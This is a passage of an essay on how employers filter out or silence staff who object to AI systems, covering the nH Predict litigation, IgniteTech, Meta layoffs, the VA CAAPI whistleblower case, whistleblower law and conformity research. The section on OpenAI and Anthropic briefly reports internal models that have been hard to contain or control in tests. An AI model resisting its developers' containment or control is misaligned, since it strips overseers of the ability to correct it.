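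The records have been slow to arrive. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (2026) reports that the company called a request involving hundreds of individuals and their employment records particularly complex. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and expected it to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

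No court has yet found that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care, or that naviHealth fired anyone for disagreeing with the tool. Even a verdict for the patients might not settle whether anyone was fired for that reason. The judge dismissed most of their claims in February 2025, and the rest depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

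The employment records could be more informative than the verdict. If they record how far each case manager's patients exceeded the projections and who later lost their job, a researcher could compare dismissal rates among case managers with similar patients and caseloads. This comparison wouldn't require the reasons for each dismissal, which UnitedHealth warned the court may be missing from personnel files because managers' notes aren't part of them.

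### Dismissal for refusing to use AI

At naviHealth, using the algorithm was part of the job, and the conflict was about departing from its output. Other employers have dismissed people for not using AI at all. The best-known example is IgniteTech, a business-software company. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, began a push towards AI in 2023 and went on to replace nearly 80% of the staff.

Vaughan gave a later account at a conference in June 2026, reported by Stoller (2026) in *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*. He said IgniteTech had set aside one day a week for a quarter for staff to learn AI, and some still refused. "So we had to replace them," he said, adding that if he did it again he would start with that. He had been more cautious in an August 2025 interview with Fortune, where he called the replacement extremely difficult and did not recommend it to others.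 He also told Fortune that technical staff had resisted most and dwelt on what AI couldn't do, while marketing and sales staff were keener.

If Vaughan's account is right, IgniteTech is a clear case of deliberate filtering, because the company chose whom to dismiss by their attitude to the technology. But Vaughan made that decision and has a reason to present it as necessary, and the people who left might describe their reasons differently. They had declined to use AI in their own work, which is a different kind of objection from that of a reviewer who overrides an AI system's recommendation about a patient or an applicant.

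A survey suggests that many executives are at least considering the same policy. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) describes a poll of 2,400 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe, half of them senior executives. Sixty percent of the executives said they were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI, and 77% said employees who refuse to become proficient in it wouldn't be considered for promotion or leadership roles.

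WRITER, which produced the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence, sells AI agents to businesses and benefits if managers and staff believe that refusing AI is risky. An executive who is "considering" a dismissal hasn't committed to it, and "refuse to adopt AI" could describe either someone who never opens a chatbot or someone who won't let it decide a case. The survey's headline finding, that 29% of employees admit to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, uses an even broader term. Sabotage here includes deliberately poor work, entering company secrets into public AI tools, and using tools the employer hasn't approved, so the 29% may include people who use AI eagerly but carelessly.

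### Refusing a tool and catching its errors

Dismissing refusers weakens oversight only if they would have caught errors that their replacements miss. Vaughan's description of the technical staff gives some reason to think they would have, since knowing what a system can't do helps people check it.

Better evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company that gradually introduced an assistant built on an early language model. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use or ignore them. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The gains were largest for new and less skilled agents, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The longest-serving agents were the least willing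 to follow the suggestions at first, but they caught up with their colleagues within months. Their early reluctance may have been reasonable, because they had less to learn from the assistant and copying it could have made their work worse.

But someone who refuses to open a tool never sees its output, and so cannot correct it. Among the workers in the WRITER survey who admitted to sabotage, 30% said they were afraid of losing their job to AI. That fear is understandable, but it doesn't make them better at spotting a wrong recommendation. The article also lists security risks (28%) and a badly executed company strategy (26%), which seem to be further reasons from the same group. Those are closer to the objections an employer ought to hear.

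Oversight needs an independent view to compare with the system's, and a refuser who does each case by hand keeps one. An employer could find out how valuable that is by giving refusers and willing users the same test with planted errors before dismissing anyone. None of the employers described here reports having done so. Without such a test, dismissals for refusal show that employers filter by attitude, but not that they lose people who are good at catching mistakes.

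### When AI helps choose whom to dismiss

An employer could also filter out objectors without knowing who they are, if it used a score to decide whom to dismiss and objecting lowered that score. A lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleges something similar.

*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that the employees sued in July 2026, after Meta had announced about 8,000 layoffs. They allege that Meta used AI systems to choose whom to lay off, and that the inputs included keystroke records, performance rankings produced with the help of algorithms, and dashboards of token usage, a measure of how much text a person puts through AI tools. Meta says that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

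All 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and are not objectors. They argue that nobody can build up a good score while away from work. If an employer used the token dashboards to count low AI use against people, a reviewer who worked difficult files by hand would score badly, just like a colleague on leave, and no manager would need to know that she distrusted the system.

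The public may never learn whether Meta did anything like this. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) reports that the judge declined to block the dismissals, observing that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". They had also signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, as most US workers have. An objector who lost her job because of a score would face the same obstacles, so a lack of court judgments is weak evidence that this is rare.

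### Who leaves by choice

Dismissals usually leave some record of who made them and why, but resignations often don't, and they may remove more objectors. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how people respond when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work.

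Hirschman's main worry was that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave when they have an alternative, and their complaints would have been the most effective. His starting example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who would have complained most had already switched to trucks, and the railway could survive without their business.

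Many of naviHealth's case managers were in a similar position to those customers. As licensed nurses and therapists, they could return to hospitals and clinics. Someone who felt she was harming patients had a strong reason to leave, and the most employable would lose the least by leaving. But being able to leave can also give an employee's objections more weight, because a manager who would struggle to replace an experienced nurse has good reason to listen to her before she resigns.

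Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the organization minds losing the person. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, because critics abroad were less of a nuisance. A manager who has staked their reputation on an AI system may be similarly relieved when its most persistent critic resigns.

There is little data on how often this happens. The former case managers who spoke to Ross and Herman described distress about their work, but people who talk to reporters are not a representative sample of those who left. UnitedHealth said in its memorandum that the number of former naviHealth employees since 2017 is unknown.

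The best available data on whether AI makes people resign come from the customer-support study, in which agents with access to the assistant were less likely to leave. According to the 2023 working paper, the effect was largest for agents with less than six months' experience, whose monthly rate of leaving fell by about 10 percentage points from roughly 25%. Customers also became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, which probably made the job more bearable.

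This is good evidence against the idea that AI generally drives staff away, but weaker evidence about filtering. The economists warned that the estimate could be too high if the company gave the assistant first to agents it expected to keep. The assistant also had little power over the agents, who followed its suggestions only about 38% of the time, while a case manager with a 1% target had far less freedom.

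The study also counted all departures, but filtering depends on who leaves. Suppose 20 of an office's 100 reviewers are objectors, and an AI system cuts annual departures from 25 to 15. If objectors left at the same rate as everyone else, three of the 15 would be objectors. If five were, the office would still be filtering out objectors despite its lower turnover.

### Who applies and who gets hired

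In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations become more uniform through three steps. People apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), employers choose applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). Each step may be sensible on its own, but Schneider warned that together they can leave an organization with staff too alike to notice changes in its surroundings.

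Schneider and colleagues later tested the model's prediction that managers' personalities differ systematically between organizations. They found such differences among about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations. They had data from only one point in time, so they couldn't tell which of the three steps was responsible, or whether the organizations had become more uniform. Personality is also only loosely related to a person's readiness to dispute an algorithm.

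The model still shows a gap in the evidence on resignations. If an office becomes known for following its AI system closely, some potential objectors will never apply. Records of dismissals and departures don't include them, so an office could have ordinary turnover while its share of objectors fell with every round of hiring.

Employers have begun to select openly for attitudes to AI. In an April 2025 memo, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told all employees that regular AI use was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. The following month, the software company Zapier said that all its new hires had to be fluent in AI. It published a four-step scale whose lowest grade, "unacceptable", was for people who resist AI tools and are skeptical of their value.

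That description combines refusal to use AI tools with skepticism about their worth. An employer may reasonably reject an applicant who won't use the tools the job requires, but skepticism that responds to evidence is close to what an overseer needs. Fluency may also help, because someone who has used a language model for months has probably seen it make confident mistakes. Whether such a requirement filters out good objectors therefore depends on how interviewers apply it. An interviewer who asks about a time the applicant caught an AI's error is selecting for something quite different from one who asks how much time AI saved. These companies were hiring people to work with AI, so their policies are only indirect evidence about how a benefits office would recruit its reviewers.

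Promotion works as a second round of selection. In the WRITER survey, heavy AI users were about three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a raise in the past year. They may simply have been better workers. But if employers promote people for embracing AI, the supervisors who read other people's overrides will increasingly be those who trust the system most. A small change among supervisors could matter more than losing several objectors below them.

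### What retraining teaches

Retraining changes how staff review recommendations without replacing anyone. It may make reviewers better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, which raises the hit rate H (wrong recommendations corrected), lowers the false-alarm rate F (right ones changed), or does both. It may instead make them accept more recommendations, right and wrong, which lowers H and F.

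Suppose 10% of a benefits system's recommendations are wrong. With some made-up values for H and F, the results might look like this:

| Reviewers | H | F | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| After training in judgment | 70% | 2% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| After training in compliance | 20% | 1% | 2.9% | 8.9% |

Both courses reduce the override rate, but the compliance course reduces it far more. A manager who looked only at that rate would therefore choose the compliance course, even though it makes decisions slightly worse. Compliance training can help when reviewers mostly override by mistake, so the manager needs to know whether the office's reviewers do this before ordering the training.

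The trigger for retraining is one clue to its purpose. The former naviHealth employees said managers brought up retraining when someone repeatedly departed from the algorithm. A case manager with unusually sick patients would do so even if every extension she requested was justified. Retraining meant to improve judgment would start from decisions that a later review or successful appeal had shown to be wrong, including wrongful refusals as well as wrongful extensions.

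Ross and Herman obtained a naviHealth training document that told case managers how to respond when a nursing home said a patient was unsafe to leave. The response included saying that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients nationwide and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence from the nursing home. The question is a good one if asked sincerely, because an override should rest on something about the patient that the algorithm has missed. Case managers said the talking points ignored how much patients differ.

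UnitedHealth says the company's physicians get eight to twelve weeks of training, in which they practice applying Medicare's criteria under a specialist's direction. The training gives them a standard independent of nH Predict, which they need to recognize when it is wrong. But training doesn't ensure that they use that standard, and the complaints in 2021 were about physicians who had presumably been trained in much the same way.

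AI can also teach people their jobs. When the customer-support assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they had it, so they seem to have learned good ways to answer customers from its suggestions. Spotting the assistant's mistakes is a different skill, and an employer who wants agents to have it would have to teach it separately. Few employers appear to spend much on any training. Stoller cites a Deloitte study in which executives devoted 93% of their AI budget to technology and 7% to helping the workforce adopt it.

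Compliance may be easier to reverse than a dismissal. For years, naviHealth had strict rules about which requests for nursing-home care its front-line reviewers could approve themselves. On November 8, 2023, it told them to drop those rules and use more discretion. The company said the change followed a routine review and was unrelated to growing federal scrutiny. The rules were separate from the 1% target, and nobody has reported how the reviewers used this discretion. But the nurses and therapists who had stayed despite thinking the rules wrong could start approving such requests at once.

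## Retaliation against people who report that a system is wrong

naviHealth's case managers got into trouble over a few extra days for particular patients. A report that the system itself is faulty usually threatens an employer much more. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office notices that the system misreads the earnings of seasonal workers. If she overrides it for one applicant, the office loses perhaps twenty minutes and makes one more payment. If she tells the director that the fault affects every seasonal worker, and the office has already closed 2,000 of their files, somebody has to reopen them. At an hour each, that is about a year's work for one person, and the office may then owe arrears to many of the applicants. The Australian government, for instance, had to refund hundreds of thousands of debts that it had raised through Robodebt, an automated welfare scheme.

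After a report, managers can also no longer say they didn't know, and once the AI Act's duties apply, the report could force the office to suspend the system. It may embarrass whoever chose the system, who is probably senior to the reviewer and may have praised it in public. Colleagues who worked on the system may feel that she has let the team down.

Retaliation often harms the organization too, because if it will eventually have to fix the fault, it is better off hearing about it early. But the report may embarrass the person who decides whether to renew the reporter's contract.

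### The claims tool at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays veterans monthly compensation for injuries and illnesses connected with their service. Applicants describe their conditions in their own words, which the VA has to translate into its own categories, such as tinnitus for "ringing in the ear". According to Federal News Network, 98.2% of attempts to automate this step were failing, and VA technology official Zachary Goldfine said that waiting for a person to do it added five days.

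The VA's solution was a machine-learning classifier called CAAPI (Claims Attributes Application Programming Interface), in use by 2020. It coded claims on arrival, and its codes stood unless staff who later handled the claim changed them. It did not decide who received benefits, and it was far narrower than a current language model. The VA promoted it as cutting three to five days from the wait for a decision and saving $1.5 million in labor. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *VA using machine learning to deliver veterans benefits faster* describes the $1.5 million as already saved, on more than 400,000 claims, or under $4 a claim.

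In October 2020 a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist serving a limited term in the federal government, joined the VA to help shorten the wait. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that he tested CAAPI, concluded that it made wrong predictions and that the claimed gains were not real, and told his supervisor in March 2021. His larger analysis, of 716,000 claims, found that the tool delayed claims by five days on average and complicated claims by nine weeks.

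*Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021), a fellow's post on a government website run by the General Services Administration (GSA), appears to describe the same work. Claims that came in through the AI route took 88.2 days on average, compared with 83 days for claims that staff entered by hand. The AI route was a few hours faster at intake, but staff then went on adding and removing codes for five to seven days longer, and the claims passed through an average of three locations instead of two. The AI-route claims also listed fewer medical conditions (9 compared with 11), so if anything they should have been simpler.

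The VA's savings and the fellow's delay could therefore both be real, because the savings were in labor at intake and the delay came afterwards. The promise of three to five days looks less plausible, because by the post's estimate even instant intake would have shortened the whole process by only 2.6 days. But intake had once taken weeks, so the promise may have been reasonable when the VA first made it.

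Nobody assigned claims to the two routes at random, so the AI-route claims may have been slower for some other reason. The post also contains little evidence for the complaint about wrong predictions, since about 84% of the condition codes on both routes remained after later editing.

No reviewer could have found this delay from her own files. Processing times had a standard deviation of 72 days, so she would have needed roughly 1,550 claims of each kind before a gap of 5.2 days was twice the error expected from chance. Staff could have corrected CAAPI's codes one claim at a time for years without learning that the tool was slowing claims down.

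The fellow published a blog post about the problems in April 2021, with the VA's approval. The VA then put a new version of CAAPI into production "without any modification to the classifier that underpins the API", in words Santiago quotes. The GSA post says the new version would add more labels at intake and might be faster, so something had changed, but apparently not the part the fellow had criticized. In May he took his concerns to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool because the underlying model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times".

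The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed him on July 7, 2021, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

The VA thus accepted the fellow's main conclusion at about the time it got rid of him. His objection was probably informative, in the sense of premise 4, and the agency acted on it, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that it silenced a critic to keep a bad system. But the VA also lost the person who had found the fault and could have checked whatever replaced CAAPI. The timing may also have an innocent explanation. Because the tool was about to go, the chief technology officer may have thought there was less for the fellow to do, although the fellow's job was to shorten the wait in general.

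### What the Federal Circuit decided

The fellow appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about how their agencies treat them. The board dismissed his appeal at the first stage. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that dismissal on September 22, 2026 (No. 25-1114).

The ruling concerns only jurisdiction, meaning whether the board has to consider his appeal, and not whether the VA retaliated against him. At this stage an employee only has to make a "nonfrivolous" allegation that he made a disclosure the law protects and that it contributed to the action against him. The allegation must be specific, plausible and relevant, but he doesn't have to prove it yet. FEDmanager's *Court of Appeals Reverses Dismissal of Whistleblower Case by MSPB* describes an earlier case in which the same court faulted the board for weighing the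 merits too soon.

The law protects federal employees who report illegal conduct, abuse of power, serious danger to the public, gross mismanagement, or gross waste. Reporting that an agency bought a disappointing tool would not normally qualify. But the VA processes over 1.5 million claims a year, and the court held that running an unmodified tool on live claims could plausibly be a serious error "not debatable among reasonable people".

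The fellow's data seem to have mattered a great deal. In an earlier case, the Federal Circuit (2025) upheld the board's rejection of allegations that colleagues were incompetent and that the VA was unsympathetic to veterans' claims. In the fellow's case, the judges called the disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". A reviewer who has seen 40 refusals that looked odd, but can't search the database for more, would find that standard much harder to meet.

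He still has to show that his reports contributed to his removal. The timing helps him, because by early July the official who heard his concerns in May had recommended ending his contract. Even then, the VA can win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him anyway. Under a 1999 precedent, Carr v. Social Security Administration, the board will look at the strength of the agency's reasons, the officials' motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had reported nothing.

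A concurring opinion cautioned that the ruling should not discourage experiments to reduce the VA's backlog. The concern is fair because most new tools have faults, and few managers would try one if every fault could count as gross mismanagement. But the concurrence also noted that the agency "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns. An agency can experiment freely and still respond when an analyst reports that an experiment has failed.

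More than five years passed between the fellow's removal and the ruling that the board must consider his appeal. Part of the delay may have come from the board, which had too few members to decide appeals from January 2017 to March 2022 and built up a large backlog.

VA staff have continued to raise problems of this kind. In July 2026 Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said some employees were reporting that the department's claims-processing technologies produced incorrect information (Robles 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Speaking through a politician may be safer for them than publishing an analysis under their own names, but it probably makes the details harder to check.

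### The Mayo Clinic lawsuit

A former research director at the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group based in Minnesota, describes a slower dismissal in a lawsuit she filed against the clinic in federal court on July 6, 2026. No court has ruled on her allegations. *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) summarizes the complaint and includes no response from the clinic.

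The director joined in December 2023 to run research operations and help bring Mayo's research into line with federal standards for AI. She says that her supervisor and the senior chair of the human-research review board pushed to skip or rush the review of several projects. She alleges that one project's team deleted unfavorable results to hide a 67% error rate. She also says a senior leader told her that fixing a problem would take "political capital" that he didn't want to use.

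In February 2025 she reported her concerns to Mayo's legal department. Within days, she says, managers dropped her from leadership meetings and sent a subordinate in her place. In March she received a $7,000 raise and a note of thanks. Weeks later, according to the complaint, managers told her to resign or face consequences in her personnel file, and then put her on a corrective plan for poor "cultural fit". After what she calls a cursory review, the human resources department found that the plan complied with company policy. While she was on medical leave, Mayo eliminated her job in a layoff that affected nobody else. She applied for 15 other jobs at Mayo and got one interview. Her employment ended on December 1, 2025.

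If her account is right, her personnel file contains a performance plan, a period of leave and a layoff, so a researcher counting dismissals for dissent would miss her. She also alleges that Mayo marks people who raise compliance concerns as ineligible for rehire in outside verification systems those people cannot see. That would extend the filtering to other employers.

The raise is harder to fit into her account. Perhaps the managers who approved it did not know about her report, or perhaps relations broke down later for other reasons. The complaint also mentions ten separate whistleblower reports about the same project. If the people who made them kept their jobs and standing, Mayo could more easily argue that it did not punish her for reporting.

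*Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar allegation about a system that isn't AI. A former employee of the software company Oracle claims the company laid them off for warning supervisors about poor training and unresolved clinical problems in a project to modernize the VA's health records. If these cases show hostility to such reports, that hostility isn't limited to AI systems.

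### How often people suffer for reporting

Lawsuits can't show how often reporting ends badly, because people rarely sue when it goes well. The best-known figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, more than either auditors or the stock-market regulator did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under duress or seen their duties change significantly.

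The 82% figure covers only employees whose names became known, in frauds that came to light at large companies. It leaves out most of the people who risked retaliation by reporting a problem, such as an employee who told her manager, saw the problem fixed and went back to work. It therefore doesn't measure the overall risk of blowing the whistle, though people often quote it that way.

Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem and 200 of them suffer retaliation. Half of those 200 become publicly known because they sue or talk to reporters, compared with 5% of the other 800. The public then knows of 100 people who suffered retaliation and 40 who didn't, so the retaliation rate among known whistleblowers is 71%, although the rate among all 1,000 is 20%.

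Surveys of whole workforces avoid much of this problem and usually give lower figures. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) found that about a third of federal employees who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals, a share similar to that in its 1992 survey. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), a large study edited by A. J. Brown, found that 22% of public servants who had made reports said managers or colleagues had treated them badly.

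Surveys of retaliation also have problems. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, found that 44% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2017 said they had experienced retaliation, compared with 79% in 2020. Employers are unlikely to have become so much more vindictive in three years, so part of the rise probably reflects who answered and what they counted as retaliation. These surveys also leave out people who stayed silent because they feared retaliation, and they may count being ignored by colleagues the same as being fired.

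A reasonable starting estimate is that a fifth to a third of public employees who report a problem suffer some form of retaliation. Presumably fewer lose their jobs. This estimate isn't based on reports about AI, and most of the research concerns wrongdoing. A faulty AI system may break no law, so reporting it could be less threatening to managers but also leave the reporter with less protection.

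### Dissent inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees of AI companies build the systems they criticize and usually do not review a model's decisions about individual people. They are also well paid and can easily find other jobs, which ought to make it less risky for them to disagree.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for a time made it very expensive for departing staff to keep the right to criticize it. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported for Vox that the company asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to do so. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. The terms also forbade people to mention that the agreement existed. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

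People who have left an organization can usually still speak out, often more freely than before, although Hirschman's account treats exit and voice as alternatives. OpenAI's agreement discouraged this too, by putting former employees' vested equity at risk if they criticized the company. After the press reported this in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticize it.

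In the same month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, left, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Fortune that August that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly capable AI, about 16 remained. The company was growing fast at the time. His count is one of the few published figures that come close to measuring filtering directly, but it is a critic's estimate, and he gave no departure rate for comparable staff in other teams.

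In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

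More than two years later, dissent inside the companies appears to be widespread. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop.

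This is good evidence against a strong form of the filtering claim, because the two companies still employ many people who object to something central to their business, years after the best-known departures from OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that no filtering has happened, because it doesn't show what share of employees object, and no comparable count exists for 2024. The models have also changed. If they have become more alarming, the number of objectors could rise even while the most determined ones keep leaving.

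Some of those who left OpenAI took their objections to a competitor. Leike went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. When one company filters out objectors, another can gain them, at least while it wants to hire them.

It is not yet clear whether the dissent has any effect. OpenAI responded to the Axios report by saying that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. These statements suggest that managers are listening, but they commit neither company to much. Better evidence would be a release that one of them delayed because of a specific staff objection, or a release that went ahead with the objection unanswered, but the Axios report is too recent to tell whether either has happened. The concerns reached a reporter, which may mean that some employees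 thought internal channels were not enough.

The survival of dissent at these companies is weak evidence that it would survive in the benefits office. A company has reason to listen to a leading AI researcher because she may leave for a rival. A reviewer of benefit claims is easier to replace and has fewer other jobs to go to.

### Who the law protects

The table compares three laws with a bill before the US Congress.

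| Law | People protected | Reports protected | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal employees | Breaches of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, serious danger to the public | Private companies, ordinary disagreement over policy |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, breaches of SB 53 | Other staff, contractors, organizations that only use AI |
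| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act | Harmful systems that break none of those laws |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to deal with serious dangers, some security lapses | Not in force |

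California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest AI projects reach. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law would protect an employee who assesses whether a model could escape its developer's control. It would not protect someone who reported that nH Predict was sending patients home too early, because it doesn't cover that kind of tool and each patient is harmed in a separate incident. Other employees in California have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality.

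SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists, so the law probably wouldn't protect an employee who spoke to Axios. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the reports the office reviews, which should give outsiders some idea of how often staff use the law.

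**The European Union.** The EU's whistleblower directive protects far more people. If an employer penalizes someone who made a report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, if official channels have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of one of the laws the directive lists. The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet bind the benefits office, so a reviewer who reports now that human oversight there is a sham is not reporting a breach of those duties. She may be better protected if she reports a breach of data-protection law, which the directive also covers and which already restricts fully automated decisions.

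U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. It would protect people who report on the use of AI as well as its development, so it could cover hospitals and insurers. It would also prevent employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, the obstacle that the Meta employees faced. Congress appears not to have passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

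Neither the American laws nor the EU's clearly protect a reviewer who is marked down for overriding the system too often. To be protected, she would usually have to report something larger, such as a policy of ignoring the legal criteria for benefits, and then show that the penalty resulted from her report.

Some employees can also earn a reward for reporting. The False Claims Act, one of the laws on which the former Mayo director relies, protects people who try to stop fraud against the US government. It also pays those who bring a successful case, usually 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such cases are common, but only 14% in other industries. A reward can apparently persuade employees to report fraud even when they expect considerable retaliation. But the reward depends on the government having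 lost money. A public office that wrongly refuses benefits saves money, so a reviewer who exposed those refusals would have no recovery to share.

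## Silence and group pressure among those who stay

Reviewers in the benefits office are more likely to have to decide whether to mention what they have seen in a team meeting where everyone else seems content with the system. Most will never file a report that could get them fired. Premise 3 is that those who stay speak up less, or notice less. Fear of retaliation is one reason they speak up less. Researchers have described three other processes that produce silence, and popular accounts tend to call all of them groupthink.

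### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the word "groupthink" its present meaning in the early 1970s, in a study of American foreign-policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically.

Janis's main condition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. He thought cohesion did harm only when combined with other conditions, such as isolation from outside opinion, a leader who pushes a favorite option, the lack of a methodical way to weigh evidence, or members with similar backgrounds. Stress makes matters worse, especially when nobody sees a better option than the leader's.

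He also listed eight symptoms. Members believe that the group can't fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement, and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the group.

Later research supported only parts of Janis's theory. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had historical decisions rated systematically and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted the symptoms, but cohesion did not. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller (1993) concluded that research had not supported the full theory, and that much of the apparent support came from case studies of famous failures whose outcome the researcher already knew. Robert Baron (2005) argued that Janis's conditions aren't necessary, because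 the symptoms appear in ordinary groups.

In the benefits office, groupthink would most likely affect the few managers who chose the system and meet to discuss how it is doing. If their director has already called it a success, a warning may have no effect. Groupthink is less likely among most reviewers, because they work through files alone and don't decide anything as a group.

### One dissenter, with and without an ally

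Conformity is simpler than groupthink, in that a person just goes along with a majority, perhaps while privately thinking it wrong. Asch (1955) describes the classic experiment in *Opinions and Social Pressure*. A student sat among several others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students in Asch's main series went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers, although about a quarter of them never did.

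A single opponent had almost no effect on students, who gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time. Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger majorities added little. An ally who gave the right answers cut errors to about a fourth, or roughly 9%. Errors also fell to 9% even when the other dissenter was wrong, choosing a line further off than the majority's.

Asch then tested what happened when the student lost the ally. In one version, the ally switched to the majority's answers after six rounds, and the student began to give in about as often as students who had never had an ally. In the other, the ally left the room for an appointment with the dean, and the student's errors also rose, but by less.

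Applying Asch's result to offices is an inference, but if it holds, colleagues keep some of their confidence when an objector resigns and lose more of it when she stays and starts confirming everything. Pressing an objector into agreement could then silence more people than letting her leave. But Asch's ally left for a harmless reason that everyone had heard in advance, whereas dismissing someone for objecting also serves as a warning to her colleagues.

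The basic result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. When they used political statements instead of lines, 38% of answers conformed. Textbooks sometimes exaggerate this conformity. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, points out that about two thirds of the answers under pressure were still independent, and that some students may have really doubted what they saw. A reviewer has more room for doubt than those students did, since it is much harder to tell whether an applicant left a job for good cause than to judge the length of a line.

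### What happens when allies leave

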